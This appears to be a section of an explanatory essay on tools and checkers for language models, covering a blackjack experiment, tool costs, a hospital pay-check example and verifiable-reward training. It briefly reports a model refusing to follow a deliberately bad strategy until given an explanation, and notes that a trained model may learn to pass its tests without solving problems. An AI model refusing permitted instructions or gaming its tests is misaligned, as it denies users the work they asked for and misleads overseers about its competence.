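One engineer's account in O'Reilly Radar describes a small system that used both routes. A language model played hundreds of hands of blackjack, following strategies written in plain English, while ordinary code dealt the cards and checked the results. Early runs had a pass rate of 37%. The model added up cards incorrectly, skipped the dealer's turn or ignored its strategy, and one wrong total ruined every later decision in the hand.

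Even that figure took some work to obtain. The first run reported 57%, but an AI step that was supposed to enforce the checks was passing almost everything. Three AI advisers reviewed the system and missed the fault, which the engineer found by looking at the overall numbers. The true rate was 31%, and it rose as follows:

| Change | Pass rate | Nines gained |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler data, no split hands | 31% to 37% | 0.04 |
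| Model writes out running totals | 37% to 48% | 0.08 |
| Lookup table replaces an AI judge | 48% to 79% | 0.39 |
| Fixed format for the dealer's turn | 79% to 81% | 0.04 |
| Prompt explains a strange rule | 81% to 84% | 0.07 |
| Newer model from another company | 84% to 94% | 0.43 |

The engineer emphasizes the jump from 48% to 79%. An AI judge had been scoring whether each player followed the strategy, and it was wrong 73% of the time because it applied other ideas about blackjack. Replacing it with a few lines of code that looked up the right move recovered more than 150 correctly played hands that the judge had rejected. The change made the scoring more accurate but did not improve the player.

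Changing the model added only 10 points, but it gained slightly more in nines because it cut the remaining failures from 16% to 6%. The change came after the other repairs, so the table can't show how well the new model would have done at the start. Dropping split hands also made the task easier rather than solving it.

Code worked perfectly for dealing cards, checking totals and comparing moves with a table, but it could not make the model interpret a strategy written in English or keep track of a whole hand. One strategy called for taking another card on 18, which most players would consider a terrible move, and the model refused until the prompt included an explanation that the bad play was deliberate. The engineer suspects that the last 6% of failures come from arithmetic and tracking that the model still does itself.

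### Costs

A tool can make each answer cheaper. In the puzzle experiment, Pati and colleagues recorded the price and the delay for each attempt. Dividing the total price by the number of puzzles solved gives the cost of a right answer:

| Model | Cost per right answer, no tools | Cost per right answer, with tools | Delay, no tools | Delay, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $0.42 | $0.19 | 175 s | 91 s |
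| Claude Opus 4.7 | $1.00 | $0.27 | 126 s | 68 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.36 | $0.25 | 51 s | 94 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.02 | $0.02 | 9 s | 49 s |

Tools saved money and time for the models that had been reasoning at length, because a short program replaced thousands of words, but they slowed down the models that had been answering quickly. Flash-Lite with tools solved nearly as many puzzles as GPT-5.5 without them, at about a twentieth of the cost per right answer. Extra calls are not always worth the money, though. Li and colleagues found that questions requiring several linked facts used the most additional tokens of any task they tested but improved by only 4 points on average.

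The hospital alone pays to build a check, whereas a model's developer spreads the cost of training over all its customers and tasks. Suppose a check for pay questions costs $70,000 to build and run for a year. At the prices used earlier ($5 for a human review and $200 for an undetected error), a good check cost $0.92 per question and the best alternative cost $5. The check saves $4.08 per question and pays for itself after about 17,000 questions.

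Now suppose a new model cuts the error rate from 10% to 1%. Using it costs $2 per question without a check and about $0.32 with the same check. The saving has fallen to $1.68 per question, so the check needs about 42,000 questions to pay for itself. A better model can therefore make a check uneconomic for a small hospital but not for a large one. If an undetected error costs $20,000 instead of $200, as it might with drug doses, the check still saves much more than it costs.

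General tools avoid most of this expense. A calculator, a Python interpreter or the Lean kernel works for every user and needs no adjustment for pay questions. Tools for particular subjects transfer less well. *ToolLibGen* (2025) describes a system that automatically builds libraries of such tools from solved problems. The tools helped most on problems the system had already processed, and by only 2% to 3% on new ones. A plain code interpreter did not always beat reasoning in words, so specialized tools can still be worth having where the same kind of problem recurs.

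The human work of stating what counts as correct is harder to avoid. A better model can draft the rule, but someone at the hospital still has to decide whether a year at another hospital counts as service, and has to revisit the rule when the policy changes.

Models have made programming much less work, and they can write tools for jobs they do badly themselves. O'Reilly Radar describes a game in which an engineer had ChatGPT 5.3 Instant count certain words in seven sentences and update a score. The correct result was 60, but two runs ended at 44 and 14. The engineer then asked the model to write a short script for the same rules, and reports that such a script gives the right answer every time.

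### Checkers that train the model

Much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming comes from using checkers during training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several solutions to a problem and a program marks each one right or wrong. Training then makes the successful solutions more likely. In a simple version, the adjustment for a solution y to a problem x is proportional to

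(r − r̄) × ∇ log p(y | x)

Here r is 1 if the checker accepts the solution and 0 if it rejects it, and r̄ is the average of r over all attempts at the problem. The last term is the direction of parameter change that makes that solution more probable. If the checker accepts 4 of 16 attempts, r̄ is 0.25, so each accepted solution gets a weight of 0.75 and each rejected one a weight of −0.25. If it rejects all 16, every weight is zero and the problem does not change the model's parameters.

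Tools help with that last difficulty. *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. At the start of training, for 36% of the problems, at least one attempt that used code succeeded while every attempt in words alone failed. Without code, those problems would have given the model no successful solution to learn from. As training continued, the model wrote more code and more of it ran without errors.

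The benefit of a tool doesn't have to shrink as models get larger if they are trained to use it. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) reports average improvements of 14.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model and 14.8% for a 30-billion-parameter one. Both models also gave shorter answers and, on most benchmarks, reasoned without tools at least as well as before. Bellam's models, by contrast, had no special training with their tools.

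Scaling and checking are therefore less separate than the debate suggests, because a developer who spends more compute on this kind of training needs a checker to decide what to reward. Arachne notes that the method produces steady gains in mathematics and programming but not in other fields that depend on knowledge. Legal argument and policy advice lack a good outside check on a model's answers, and for the same reason they lack a good reward for training it. Companies are building simulated workplaces to provide rewards for more kinds of office work, but it is uncertain how far this will extend the method.

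A stronger model also makes outside tools and checks more useful. It writes better search queries and more accurate formal statements, and it finds proofs that a weaker model would miss. The kernel that checks those proofs becomes useful for many more theorems, though it is no stricter than before. Claude could prove properties of 123 software libraries only because it had become good enough at writing proofs.

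A model trained with a checker still needs one when it answers, because training makes right answers more frequent but doesn't guarantee any particular answer. The model may also have learned to pass its training tests without solving the problems, so the developer should keep a separate set of tests for deciding which answers to accept.

### What survives a change of model

Some outside help quickly becomes unnecessary. Anthropic reports that earlier Claude models struggled with Pokémon FireRed even with extra tools, while Fable 5 finished it with little more than images of the screen. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic also advises developers to drop the verification instructions they wrote for earlier models, because these make Claude Opus 5 check too much.

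The table shows how a better model is likely to affect each kind of help.

| Kind of help | Effect of a better model |
|---|---|
| Current records, such as the pay table | Still necessary, because the model cannot know them |
| Calculator, proof kernel, format rules | Same guarantee, but fewer errors to prevent on easy tasks |
| Fixed limits on what an agent may do | Same guarantee, and more important if the agent gets more freedom |
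| Written specifications and test questions | Reusable until the hospital's rules change |
| Measured false acceptance rate | Out of date, because the new model makes different mistakes |
| Step-by-step prompts, memory aids, search aids | Often unnecessary and sometimes harmful |

As models improve, help from a tool remains useful if it supplies information from outside the model or enforces a rule whatever the model does, but becomes less useful if it only makes up for a particular model's weakness. One tool can provide both kinds of help. The pay table will still be necessary next year, but a program that helps the model find the right row may not be.

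A hospital can find out by running the same test questions on the new model with each tool switched on and off. For search aids, it can also borrow Bellam's idea of fake tools and have the aid return random entries. If the model does just as well with those, the hospital can stop paying for the aid.
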